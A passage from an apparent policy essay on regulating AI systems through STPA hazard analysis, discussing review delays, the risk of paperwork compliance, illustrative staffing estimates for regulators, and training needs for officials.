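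If a supplier releases a new version of its model every month and an official takes three months to review a filing, then by the time she accepts it, the hospital is using a model three versions newer than the one in the filing. McDermid and colleagues concede that engineers do most classical safety work by hand, which is "intractable" at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI.

Good records make a hazard analysis easier to update. Mylius suggests linking every safeguard to the scenario it prevents, and through that to the unsafe control action, the hazard and the loss. If a new version of the AI system writes its drafts in a different format, the team can then find and revise only the entries that depend on the format. He also expects language models to take over part of the analysis, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using them to search for ways other models go wrong. Carlucci and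 colleagues, who used a language model in their own analysis, warn that it can skew which scenarios people consider. If one AI system writes the analysis of another, both could also fail for the same reason, a common-cause failure of the kind engineers worry about elsewhere.

AI systems change too quickly for officials to approve every version. The law could still require operators to check each change and have officials later review how well they did so, but operators would need staff who can do these checks all year.

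The more serious danger is that the analysis becomes paperwork, as the Nimrod's safety case did. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that registration for a three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most who attended enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. These were volunteers at a company that believes in the method. Managers who only want to satisfy a law would have even less reason to do the work properly, and many would hire a consultant to fill in a template.

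Mylius answers that a team can start with the losses that matter most and keep the analysis "action-focused", a lesson he takes from the Nimrod inquiry. A regulator can encourage this by testing the claims in a filing. If a hospital writes that its software rejects orders with an empty box, an inspector can submit one to check. Without such inspections, the proposal would fail in practice because of paperwork, whatever the statute required.

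### Who would read the filings

The number of officials needed depends mainly on what they have to read. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals, each with five AI systems that could kill a patient, and the hospitals chose these systems from 100 products sold by suppliers. A reviewer has about 200 working days a year. These figures are invented, but they show how much the design of the law affects the number of officials needed.

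| What officials do each year | Work | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read every hospital's filing | 5,000 filings at 10 days each | 250 |
| Read one analysis of each product and inspect one hospital in ten | 100 analyses at 20 days each, and 100 visits at 10 days each | 15 |

The weakness of the cheaper arrangement is that an inspector would visit each hospital only about once in ten years, while the staffing and workload that worry the engineers differ from one hospital to the next. An agency could visit sooner where the hospital's own measurements look bad or staff complain.

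Frontier developers need a different kind of attention, because there are few of them and each could do great harm. Nuclear power is a rough comparison. In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,900 staff and the country had 94 commercial power reactors, or roughly 31 people per reactor, though some of the staff regulated nuclear fuel or radioactive materials in medicine and industry instead. At that ratio, overseeing the five largest AI developers would take about 150 people, which a national government could afford. Salaries would be a harder problem, because the companies under inspection want to hire the same specialists.

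To judge the hospital's filing, a team would need somebody who knows hazard analysis, somebody who has worked on a ward, and somebody who understands how language models fail. Thomas (2024) writes in *STPA Introduction* that newcomers need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Mylius thinks a few weeks of study would be enough for someone who already works in system safety. Google's trainers found it very hard to teach people to draw a useful control structure in two days, mainly because beginners struggled to choose the right level of detail. In their first such class, seven participants brought seven different systems, and the instructors could barely learn enough about each to comment on it. Officials who reviewed filings from every industry would often face the same problem.

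This is a reason to use sector regulators, who at least know their own field. But they lack the legal powers and capacity to look beyond it, as McDermid and colleagues note of shipping authorities. A maritime authority that had assessed an AI voyage planner couldn't investigate whether a fault in the underlying model also affected hospitals. McDermid and colleagues propose a national AI regulator, and the maritime authority would have to tell it about any problem that might affect other sectors. Sector regulators would also have to change how they work to hear a red team argue against a company's safety case.

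Capacity therefore limits how soon such a law could start and how many systems it could cover at first. A legislature could begin with the largest developers and one or two sectors that already have safety inspectors. It could also gather better evidence before expanding the law. Mylius proposes that an AI company assign one or two people to analyse a single threat with STPA, compare the result with the hazards its current process has found, and record the cost. A regulator could run the same trial at several companies and hospitals, with separate teams using HAZOP and FMEA on the same systems. This would provide the comparison that Google's pilot lacked.
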